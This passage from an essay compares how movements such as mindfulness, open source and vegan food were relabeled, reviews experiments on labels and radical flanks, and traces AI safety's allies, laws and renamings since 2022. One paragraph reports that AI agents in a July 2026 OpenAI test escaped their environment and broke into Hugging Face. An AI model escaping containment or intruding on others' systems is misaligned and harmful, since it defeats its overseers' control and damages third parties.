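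Kabat-Zinn had already answered part of this criticism in his 2011 article, where he wrote that the ethics of his course were "more implicit than explicit". He argued that medicine already requires practitioners to do no harm and put the patient first, and that instructors should teach by example. He expected them to attend long retreats and never to ask patients for more daily practice than they did themselves. This answer is reasonable for a hospital but weaker for a company or an army, which has no duty to put the meditator's interests above its own. The critics' charge would be easier to judge if researchers compared how people behaved after learning mindfulness with and without its ethical teachings.

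### Substance, secrecy and control of the money

| Case | What changed | Evidence of intent | Who controlled the money or permission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent design | The terms, but hardly the doctrine | Private drafts that emerged under subpoena | School boards, subject to the courts | A court rejected it as creationism |
| Nanotechnology | The research that the word described | An open dispute in print | Federal agencies | Funding for the field, but little for assemblers |
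| Mindfulness | The religious language and setting, but not the meditation | The founder's own published account | The hospital, and later anyone who paid for courses | Wide acceptance, and a dispute about ethics |

A new label can succeed even if the product stays the same. Open source kept the code and licences of free software, and companies accepted it. It matters more whether the relabelers removed what their audience objected to. Raymond could leave out the politics of free software and still offer managers the same programs. Kabat-Zinn feared that doctors would dislike the religious setting of meditation, and patients could meditate without it. But *Pandas* still taught creationism, which is what the Supreme Court had objected to.

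Secrecy made matters worse for the publishers of *Pandas*, because their drafts contradicted what they told the court. A hostile lawyer could also have used some of Kabat-Zinn's statements. He sometimes thought of his clinic as "guerilla theater within medicine", and he describes "mindfulness" as a "place-holder for the entire dharma", which is almost Buell's word. But Kabat-Zinn published these remarks himself. His early scientific papers cited Buddhist sources, and the introduction to his 1990 book stated the course's origins. He told Tricycle that the clinic was not "a closet religious organization trying to infiltrate medicine", although he admitted that many colleagues did not want to know exactly what he taught. Raymond and Friedrich also explained their strategies in public interviews. Opponents can still criticize a published motive, but they can no longer expose it. This comparison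 slightly favours Kabat-Zinn, since nobody has subpoenaed his private drafts, and his frankest account appeared three decades after the hospital accepted him.

Control of the money mattered most in nanotechnology. Drexler supplied the name and much of the excitement, but federal agencies awarded the grants and he had nothing to withhold from them. Kabat-Zinn depended on an institution too, and about 20 years after he founded the clinic, his successor had to save it from being dissolved. But Kabat-Zinn and his colleagues ran the course themselves, so the hospital's money paid for roughly what he had intended. They could not stop companies from attaching the word "mindfulness" to whatever they liked, much as the Open Source Initiative could not stop firms from misusing "open source".

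All three conditions come from cases whose outcomes were already known, so they are hypotheses that need testing on other movements.

### What AI safety's funders have studied

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had looked into the history of movements well before FTX collapsed. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote its 2017 report, chose his cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk as it stood in mid-2016, and partly because good sources existed. He read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other fields more quickly, and warned that his impressions of those other fields were even more likely to be wrong.

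Muehlhauser partly avoided the bias towards success by including two fields that had hardly grown, Drexler's version of nanotechnology and cryonics. Cryonics, the practice of preserving people at low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them, had attracted only about 250 people since the 1960s. He thought advocates of both fields had sought publicity before doing much technical work, and had been dismissive of the chemists and cryobiologists whose help they needed. Those scientists then tried to shut them out. By one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists changed their societies' rules to keep cryonicists from joining and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser was very unsure whether any of this had slowed the two fields, since doubts about whether their ideas could work might be enough to explain the lack of growth.

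Muehlhauser mentions names only in passing in his report. Bioethics took over from medical ethics under a new name and was very successful. In 1972, none of the American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84 per cent of schools required one in medical ethics or bioethics. He attributes this success mainly to doctors' neglect of the subject and to early funders, who spent perhaps $10 million to $20 million. He explains the rise of free-market economics largely by its appeal to big business and the rich, who could afford to promote it, and he doubts the same strategy would work for ideas without such backers.

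The passage most relevant to relabeling is from Steven Teles's history of the conservative legal movement, which Muehlhauser quotes at length. Teles denies that conservative lawyers succeeded simply by "more effectively packaging or marketing their ideas". In his account, they argued among themselves for decades and abandoned several theories of how judges should read the Constitution before settling on its "original meaning", so the new phrase followed a real change in their views.

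Open Philanthropy also supported histories of nuclear nonproliferation, of student movements and of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discussed the dangers of nuclear weapons. Judging by their titles, none of these seems to be a study of renaming. But the funder kept a copy of the Drexler–Smalley letters on its website, and Muehlhauser knew that Drexler had lost his place in the field he had created. He treated that history as a warning against antagonizing scientists in neighbouring fields, and did not ask how Drexler might have kept control of the word "nanotechnology".

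## Experiments on labels and radical groups

The term "open source" spread at the same time as Linux and Apache, so its own effect is hard to separate from theirs. Experimenters can avoid this problem by presenting the same thing to people under different names, as they have done with food and climate change. To test whether moderates gain from having radicals in their movement, experimenters have also described a moderate group in the same words to everyone while varying the behaviour of a more radical group.

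### Taking "vegan" off the menu

Berke and Larson (2023), in *The negative impact of vegetarian and vegan labels*, tested the effect of leaving the word "vegan" off a menu in two field studies and then an online study. In the field studies, according to Food & Beverage Insider's *Study: Vegan, vegetarian labels are a turn-off to consumers*, people chose between two menu items on a registration form that was randomly assigned to include the label or omit it. In the second field study, 33.9 per cent chose the vegan option when it was labeled vegan and 63.8 per cent when it was not, Plant Based News reports.

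Small tests can exaggerate an effect. The first test had 160 people, according to New Nutrition Business' *Vegan labelling a turn-off for consumers?* If half of them saw each menu, chance could move the difference by about 15 percentage points in either direction. But the larger online study, with participants from several American states, also found that labels made people significantly less likely to choose vegan and vegetarian dishes. Berke expected the labels to put men off more than women, but told PsyPost, in *Removing vegan labels could make these food options more appealing*, that he found no evidence of this.

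In *Don't say "vegan" or "plant-based"*, Sleboda, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2023) studied a much larger sample of 7,341 people, representative of American adults. Participants chose between two gift baskets from an online shop, one with salami and brie and the other with hummus, olives and dried fruit. Everyone saw what was in both baskets, but the researchers randomly varied which of five labels each participant saw on the basket without meat and dairy. Ten participants received the basket they had picked, so the choice was not purely hypothetical.

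| Label on the basket without meat and dairy | People who chose it, per hundred | Difference from "vegan" |
|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 20 | – |
| Plant-based | 27 | +7 |
| Healthy | 42 | +22 |
| Sustainable | 43 | +23 |
| Healthy and sustainable | 44 | +24 |

Sleboda and colleagues also give these results as odds, which can make the effect sound larger than it is. Among people who saw "vegan", 20% chose the basket and 80% did not, so the odds were 0.25. Among those who saw "healthy", 42% chose it and 58% did not, so the odds were about 0.72, nearly three times as high. After adjusting for age, politics, diet and other characteristics, the researchers put the ratio at 3.04. But the share of people who chose the basket only doubled, a rise of 22 percentage points, and 58% of those who saw "healthy" still preferred the salami and brie. With nearly 1,500 people in each group, chance would rarely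 move that difference by more than three or four points.

The experiment had no unlabelled basket, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from dropping "vegan" and how much from adding an attractive claim. For a movement, the first would mean giving up its parent identity and the second would mean changing its argument. Berke and Larson did include an unlabelled option, and their results suggest that the word "vegan" itself puts people off. Sleboda and colleagues cite a Danish study in which meat eaters chose a dish less often when the menu called it "vegan" or "plant-based" than when it had no label.

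People may be reacting to vegans as much as to the food. Sleboda and colleagues quote a meat eater in an American focus group who said, "If I became a vegan, my family and friends would hate me." The gain from the "healthy" and "sustainable" labels was largest among people who ate red meat, and it was similar among Biden and Trump voters.

Evidence from real purchases is weaker. In a University of California cafeteria, according to the same paper, dishes without meat and dairy made up 0.24 per cent of purchases under the label "vegan" and 0.19 per cent under "plant-based". This reverses the order in the gift-basket experiment, but it matters less than how few people bought these dishes under either name. A new label can have a large effect when people must choose between two similar items and almost none when they have many familiar alternatives. Climate labels have had mixed results too.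 Low-carbon dishes rose from 46 to 56 per cent of purchases in a Swiss university cafeteria after labels appeared, but similar labels had no effect in a Norwegian one.

### Names for meat that few people have eaten

A name could matter more for cultivated meat than for vegan food, because most people already have an opinion of vegan food but few have tasted cultivated meat. In *What's in a name?*, Bryant and Barnett (2019) divided 185 people into four groups and gave each group a different name for cultivated meat. People responded more negatively to "lab-grown meat" than to "clean meat". A later paper, *The Impact of Product Name on Consumer Responses to Meat Alternatives*, explains that "lab-grown" draws attention to how unnatural the product is, and notes that Bryant and Barnett did not test whether the name changed beliefs about specific qualities of the meat.

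With about 46 people per name, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences. It supports the claim that "lab-grown" is a bad name for selling the product, but it is too small to rank the better names.

The Good Food Institute's tests show that such rankings can be unstable. In its earlier research, "clean meat" did clearly better than "cultured meat". When it later polled more than 1,000 American consumers, the two names were about equally appealing, as were "craft meat" and "slaughter-free meat". The institute may have asked different questions in the two tests, so the second does not refute the first.

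In the later poll, the least appealing name, "cell-based meat", was also one of the two that best described the product and distinguished it from ordinary meat. A company that chooses a more appealing but vaguer name may sell more at first and then face complaints that it misled people.

In these tests, each person sees one name and no opposing view. In public debate, people hear a company say "cultivated" and a rancher or a judge say "lab-grown" about the same product. An experiment that showed people both names, each from the side that uses it, would better show how much control a movement has over its label.

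### "Global warming" and "climate change"

In the best-known experiment on political labels, reported in *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011) asked 2,267 American adults in 2009 whether they thought the phenomenon was real. Among Republicans, 44.0 per cent said yes when the question used "global warming" and 60.2 per cent when it used "climate change". Democrats' answers barely changed, with 86.9 per cent saying yes to "global warming" and 86.4 per cent to "climate change". The gap between the parties was therefore 42.9 percentage points with "global warming" and 26.2 with "climate change".

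Changing the name seems to have reduced a deep political division by more than a third, but the researchers also changed the rest of the question. One version asked whether the world's temperature might have been "going up" over the past 100 years, and the other asked whether it might have been "changing". Someone who thinks that temperatures rise and fall naturally could say no to the first and yes to the second without reacting to either label. Part of the effect may therefore come from this difference in wording. The Republicans who said yes also might not support a carbon tax.

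Schuldt and colleagues also found that, on their websites, conservative think tanks preferred "global warming", the term that made Republicans more doubtful, while liberal ones preferred "climate change", as one would expect if each side used the words that helped it. Similarly, opponents of cultivated meat kept using the name that its supporters had tried to drop.

Later experiments on the two terms produced results that seem to conflict, so the 16-point difference is not a reliable estimate of what a new name can do. Recent work on longer climate messages, which change the argument as well as the words, has mostly found small effects. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues first made five attempts to replicate three widely cited strategies, with 3,216 participants, and found limited evidence that they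 worked. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. A journal accepted the plan for this second study before anyone knew the results, which is what makes it a registered report, so the researchers could not choose the analysis with the most impressive result.

Six of the ten messages changed several of the measured attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points. The messages worked about equally well on supporters of different parties. Framing theory would suggest more variation, since it holds that people respond to arguments that fit their existing values.

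Another replication tested that idea more directly. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (Wolsko and colleagues, 2016) studied how moral framing affects attitudes to climate change and conservation. *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) repeated the study with a plan published in advance and did not reproduce the effect. Neither project tested a change of name alone, which may work differently from a paragraph of argument. But a movement that restates its case in its opponents' moral language to win them over should expect to gain a few people in every hundred at best.

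### Radical tactics and radical aims

Haines showed that moderate civil rights groups received more money while radicals were active, but could not show that the radicals caused the increase. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the idea with random assignment. They also separated a group's aims from its tactics, which usually occur together.

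Their first experiment had 1,116 American participants, with equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents. Each person read about two animal rights groups. The first group varied in two ways:

- Its aim was either to improve conditions on factory farms and reduce meat-eating, or to end all human use of animal products.
- Its tactics were either peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocking traffic, throwing animal blood and entrails on delivery trucks and, in some cases, advocating violence against farmers.

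Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it. On a seven-point scale, average support was 5.25 among people who had first read about radical tactics and 5.01 among the rest. The first group's aims had no significant effect on support for the second.

The second experiment repeated the design with climate groups and 1,656 participants from the same online panel. The researchers published their plan beforehand. This time the first group's radical tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderate group was 73.15 on a 100-point scale after radical tactics and 69.31 after peaceful ones. Willingness to attend its events or sign its petitions was also higher after radical tactics, at 53.13 compared with 48.88. The first group's aims again made no significant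 difference.

Both gains in support are about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals differ. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics had no effect.

Simpson and colleagues explain the gain as a contrast effect. A group that signs petitions looks reasonable next to people who throw stones, and readers find it easier to identify with. The researchers suspect that tactics matter more than aims because tactics are actions a group has taken, while its stated aims may be public relations.

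In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, about four times the moderates' gain of 0.24. Radical aims reduced the group's support even more, by 1.93 points, and did not help the moderates. If this holds elsewhere, a group that is radical only in its aims will be unpopular without making more moderate groups look better. Richard Stallman wanted to end proprietary software, but he pursued that aim by writing programs, licences and essays, so these results suggest that open source supporters had little to gain from the contrast with him.

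The design probably favoured a positive result. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast easy to see. Months later, they might remember only that animal activists throw blood. There was also no opponent telling them that the two groups were really the same.

### Attempts to repeat the radical flank result

Other researchers have reached different conclusions. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, describes an experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Participants read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a public transport blockade or damage to infrastructure, while a comparison group read about none of these. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon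 tax on fossil fuel companies. Support for a more moderate climate group did not increase. This is strong evidence against a general rule that radical action helps moderate groups, because the sample was almost five times as large as Simpson's larger one and the researchers published their plan in advance.

An Austrian experiment may help explain the disagreement. In *They're going too far*, another preprint, 1,407 adults read about a moderate climate group that either distanced itself from radicals or endorsed them. The moderates gained support from the radicals' presence only when they distanced themselves. People then saw them as less radical and identified with them more. This result fits what historians found in the Texas women's movement. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to relabeling, since a new name is one way of keeping a distance. But Simpson's moderates gained support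 without mentioning the radicals, so open criticism is not always necessary.

In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues report two smaller experiments with invented newspaper articles. In one, about a British university that was cutting its sustainable catering, the presence of radicals increased support for moderates. In the other, about an American campaign against fracking, the main result was that radicals lost support. People who already sympathized with the American campaign reacted more strongly to its tactics than others did.

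| Experiment | Participants | What happened to the moderate group |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | Gained 0.24 on a 7-point scale |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | Gained 3.84 on a 100-point scale |
| *They're going too far*, Austria | 1,407 | Gained only when it distanced itself |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, France | 8,001 | No gain |
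| Dasch and colleagues, university catering | 485 | Gained |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | 455 | No clear gain, but radicals lost support |

Radicals usually become less popular in these experiments, but the results differ on whether their cause suffers too. Simpson and colleagues found no harm to people's views on wider animal or climate issues. In a German experiment, Joly found that people disliked obstructive protest but did not significantly change their support for the activists' goals. The French results do show harm to the cause, as do six earlier experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff. According to a summary by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, extreme protest in those six experiments made people identify less with causes as different as animal rights and opposition to abortion.

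### The motorway protest of November 2022

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,415 people before and after the protests. Over just two weeks, increased awareness of Just Stop Oil was linked to increased support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, and stronger identification with it.

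This study is observational. People weren't randomly assigned to hear about the protest, and the whole country was exposed to the same events that fortnight. The United Nations also held its annual climate conference that month, which could have made people think better of environmental groups. People who noticed Just Stop Oil may have differed from those who did not. A commenter on *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss*, which covers an earlier survey about the group, points out that people already concerned about the climate are more likely to hear of such protests and to be open to persuasion. Asking people twice lets researchers compare each person's answers over time, but it doesn't remove this problem if concerned people were already becoming more supportive.

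The study still adds to the experiments because its participants learned about a real group from the news rather than from a researcher's description, but the effect was small. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) write in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* that surveys around real events support the radical flank effect only "to a very small extent", and they consider the question open.

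A German study of news coverage suggests that any benefit to moderates may be brief and depend on the audience. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (2026) analyses 2,376 articles and 225,121 readers' comments about two groups, the moderate Fridays for Future and the more radical Last Generation. When coverage of Last Generation's protests increased, articles and comments in left-leaning outlets briefly became more favourable to Fridays for Future, while comments in right-leaning outlets became less favourable. Neither change appeared over longer periods. In Simpson's experiments, by contrast, Republicans and Democrats reacted alike. People who comment on news sites are not typical of the public, but unlike Simpson's participants, they are reacting to outlets that have already taken sides.

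In Britain, opponents also tied a moderate organization to a radical one. Berglund and colleagues describe how Grant Shapps, the Conservative energy secretary, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" because both opposed new licences for oil and gas. In July 2023 the researchers asked 250 people about Just Stop Oil. About 83 per cent had heard of it, but only 17 people, or 7 per cent, could describe its demand reasonably accurately. The sample was not representative, but the gap is so large that far more people in Britain probably knew the name than the demand. A name that most people recognize but few understand is useful to opponents because they can supply the meaning themselves. The label did not stop Labour from later taking office and keeping its ban on new licences.

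The group's name may also have changed how people thought it should be punished. In a 2023 survey, Berglund and colleagues asked about non-violent but disruptive protest before mentioning Just Stop Oil, and only 29 per cent supported prison sentences. In a different survey in 2024, a majority welcomed the sentences that courts had given Just Stop Oil activists. The surveys also differed in date and wording, so only a randomized test could show how much the name contributed.

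### Officials, companies and members

None of these experiments shows how potential partners react to a new name once they know the old one. A shopper may look at a label for a few seconds, but a company considering a partnership can spend months on the decision and find out where the other side's staff used to work and who pays them. The doctors who first sent patients to Jon Kabat-Zinn knew that his course had Buddhist origins, and the meat companies that invested in cultivated meat knew that animal advocates supported it.

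Institutions may prefer a different label from the one that wins a consumer test, as the Good Food Institute suspected when it turned down "slaughter-free meat". Researchers could test this by sending legislators' offices meeting requests that differ only in a randomly assigned label, and counting how many offices accept under each. This would measure only willingness to meet, which is the first step towards an alliance.

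The food experiments provide a little evidence about existing supporters. Vegans and vegetarians in Berke and Larson's online study could still find suitable food without the labels, and Berke's summary of the project reports no sign that removing them led anyone to choose meat by accident. The word mattered more to the people Sleboda and colleagues classed as vegan eaters, about 7 per cent of their sample, who responded less than others did to the new labels. But the paper contradicts itself about which label they preferred. According to the results section, they chose the basket most often when it was labelled "vegan", while the discussion says that "healthy" and "sustainable" worked better even for them. Neither study asked vegans whether they minded losing the word. A movement that wanted to know whether a new name would divide it would have to ask its own members, and repeat the question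 over several years.

None of these experiments tested the names "effective altruism", "AI safety" or "AI security". The food results are a doubtful guide to these names, because a name can put off only people who recognize it, and almost everyone who reads a menu knows what "vegan" means. Dropping "effective altruism" would make little difference to members of the public who have never heard of it, but it could matter to officials, journalists and donors who remember FTX. Those people are also the best able to discover the connection after the name is dropped.

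## AI safety's allies since 2022

If AI safety gained allies by distancing itself from effective altruism, they should have joined after the change and because the field's new argument matched something they already valued. The relevant groups are the officials, companies and donors whose support the field has wanted most.

This prediction is hard to test because AI safety never changed its identity on a particular day. FTX collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT came out, so everyone who became an ally from 2023 onwards did so after both events. The reasons allies gave are better evidence than when they became allies, but a minister who was relieved to be dealing with "AI safety" rather than effective altruism would have had no need to say so in public.

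### Allies gained and lost

| Date | Who | What they did | Main reason they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Signed a statement on extinction | Danger on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war |
| November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Signed a declaration at a British summit | Possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models |
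| September 2024 | Gavin Newsom, governor of California | Vetoed a safety bill, SB 1047 | It covered only the largest models |
| January 2025 | President Trump | Revoked Joe Biden's order on AI | It held back innovation |
| July 2025 | US senators of both parties | Voted 99 to 1 to drop a block on state AI laws | Children, artists and the rights of states |
| September 2025 | Newsom | Signed a lighter bill, SB 53 | Public safety without harm to the industry |
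| October 2025 | Scientists, clergy, conservatives and celebrities | Signed a statement against superintelligence | Loss of jobs, freedom and control, and possible extinction |
| December 2025 | Kathy Hochul, governor of New York | Signed the RAISE Act | The federal government had failed to act |
| Early 2026 | US Defense Department | Declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" | Anthropic's limits on military use |
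| July 2026 | 1,134 employees of AI companies | Signed "Pacing the Frontier" | Companies may soon automate AI research |
| September 2026 | The Trump administration | Attacked effective altruism by name | Alarmism, and the race with China |

None of the movement's supporters in the table gave its name, or its distance from effective altruism, as a reason for their support. The label appears only in the last row, as a reason for hostility.

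Advocates won much of their early government support by working inside institutions. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, lists Biden's October 2023 executive order, Britain's AI Safety Institute and the testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. Trump later revoked the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. By then, AI safety advocates had had two years or more to distance themselves from effective altruism, the cause most associated with FTX. If the effective altruism name had been the main obstacle, governments should have become more supportive over that period.

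Unions and religious leaders had their own reasons to worry about AI. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged Newsom to sign SB 1047 in 2024, a year after a strike in which its members had demanded control over digital copies of themselves. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, and Johnnie Moore, an American evangelical leader, signed the superintelligence statement, which mentioned human dignity as well as extinction. Frame alignment predicts this kind of support, but the support came from widening the argument, which did not require a new name.

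### What the letters asked for

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible. AI models had changed Hinton's mind about how soon machines might be smarter than people. He had just left Google, and he told the *New York Times* that he had once thought this was 30 to 50 years away and no longer did.

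The Center had a neutral name, but much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with effective altruism. From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the movement, quotes an estimate that the Center had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy by the time of the fight over SB 1047. The signers of 2023 either did not know about this funding or did not mind it. Nobody asked them whether they would have signed a sentence published by an organization with "effective altruism" in its name.

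In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published a more demanding statement. Its signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the 2023 statement but did not sign this one.

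Some of these allies later backed a milder request. "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders among the signers, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A day later, the letter had 1,224 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers asked for the means to slow development if it became necessary, so the Stanford Review overstates their request when it describes the letter as a call for the government to slow development.

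Who signed each letter depended on what it asked for. Company leaders signed a warning in 2023 and a request for a set of tools in 2026, but not the call for a ban in between. They may also have had a commercial reason to sign in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that no company could afford to slow down alone, so even an executive who cared only about competition would benefit from a brake that applied to all of them.

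Employees have also supported a cause close to AI safety without adopting any of its language. Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After the department moved against Anthropic, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees asked their own companies to keep to the same limits on military use of their work. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* gives their slogan as "We Will Not Be Divided".

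### State laws, Congress and the midterms

California state senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it judged models by their size and ignored how people used them. SB 53 required large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Newsom signed it a year later, after a panel of experts he had appointed recommended rules centred on transparency. The movement kept the same name throughout and won Newsom's support by asking for less.

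Legislators who pass laws on frontier AI use the word "safety" themselves. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three such state laws called them "safety laws" in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They urged the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing their work, because they saw danger in building very capable systems before solving alignment, the problem of making a system pursue the goals its developers intend.

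In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Stanford Review reports that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in Congress two days later and cited the break-in as proof that the danger was no longer theoretical. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended bill of his own the same day. Lieu was already an ally, having signed the extinction statement in 2023, but the incident gave him an occasion to act. Both men had accepted donations from Anthropic, which the Review treats as suspicious, though companies usually give to politicians who already work on their issues.

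The midterm elections that November tested AI safety's political strength more directly. Two opposing networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought each other (NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*).

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Backers | Anthropic, Amodei and other safety advocates | Venture capitalists and technology executives |
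| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

The win rates are less informative than they look because many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler 2026) also reports that both networks largely withdrew from most general-election contests. Public First lost the primary it cared about most. It spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million to help defeat him.

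Leading the Future's victory lost it some support. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed out of giving the group another $25 million after his employees protested, and the group's only named Democratic donor said he would not give again. Wiener won a seat in Congress, as did Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Public First also backed Republicans, including Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has proposed evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks.

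A Republican can presumably accept help more easily from a group called Public First than from one with "altruism" in its name. This is the most plausible benefit of relabeling in the record, but it does not appear in the evidence because candidates do not announce which donors they would have turned down.

### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. According to the organization, its leaders first debated a new name that February and were ready to keep the old one if they found nothing better. A naming agency proposed "Coefficient", the term for a number that multiplies whatever it is paired with.

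The organization gave three reasons:

- Outsiders still thought it was simply the staff of Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, although it now advised many other donors.
- People confused it with better-known bodies. Some journalists had taken it for part of OpenAI.
- "Open" had partly referred to a habit of publishing notes on nearly every conversation with an expert, and it had stopped doing that as it grew.

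The leaders' reasons for the new name do not include effective altruism. The organization had chosen the name before 10 November, when Roytburg (2025) reported that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" paid for by effective altruist billionaires. Growing attacks on the movement could still have influenced the choice, but the old name, "Open Philanthropy", did not advertise a link with effective altruism either, so replacing it did little to hide one. The funder told effective altruists that its relations with them had not changed, and it still chooses causes by the movement's usual criteria.

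Open Philanthropy attracted new donors before it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. According to an essay by its chief executive (Coefficient Giving, 2025), it directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than double that in 2025 before the announcement. Its two big shared funds were for reducing lead poisoning ($125 million) and speeding up economic growth ($120 million). These donors had not joined to support AI safety. Bill Gates praised the organization in a press release (Coefficient Giving, 2025), but he was hardly a new ally, since his foundation had won money in a competition that Open Philanthropy ran in 2022. If the new name has an effect, outside donations to the AI fund in particular should rise in later years.

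### From AI safety to AI security

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The change dropped the field's own name, "AI safety", and had nothing to do with effective altruism, a label the institute had never used for itself.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change". But the government also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which was less reassuring to some of the people who had relied on it. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office. When it opened in 2023, its planned work had included AI's effects on society as well as misuse and loss of control.

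The change therefore mattered more to AI ethics than to people who worry about catastrophe. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology's effects on society, objected to the exclusion of bias, while researchers on loss of control kept their place. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, with partners including Canada's AI institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. Alignment has little to do with ordinary policing, so the institute had not limited itself to crime under its new name.

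It is less clear whom the word "security" was meant to please. Three days before the announcement, the US vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Kyle did not cite the speech as a reason when he made his announcement at a security conference in Munich, but many observers connected the two. Four months later, the US government turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on national security.

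The word "security" has since proved useful in Washington. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum, both from June 2026, as a turn to caution by an administration that had begun by removing its predecessor's rules. Three months later, the same administration was mocking fears about AI safety. This is what one would expect if officials accept a concern when it is called security and reject it when it is called safety. But the two words also cover different demands, since security includes testing whether a model helps with bioweapons, which does not slow anyone down, while safety includes pacing frontier development, which would.

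### Opponents and the old label

Opponents noticed the change of language early and treated it as evidence of bad faith. During the 2024 fight over SB 1047, From the New World defined AI safety as "the fusion of Effective Altruism and pre-existing political interests to control AI". It quoted a complaint about the "nonpartisan and official-sounding names" of groups such as the Center for AI Safety, and argued that effective altruists had begun to restate their case in terms of terrorism and national security.

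A person who never uses the label can still be given it. In September 2025 Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* called Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, a leader of the effective altruism movement. A RAND spokesperson rejected the description, but Fox had found a 2017 talk in which Matheny told effective altruists that there were many jobs for them in government, which made the denial less convincing.

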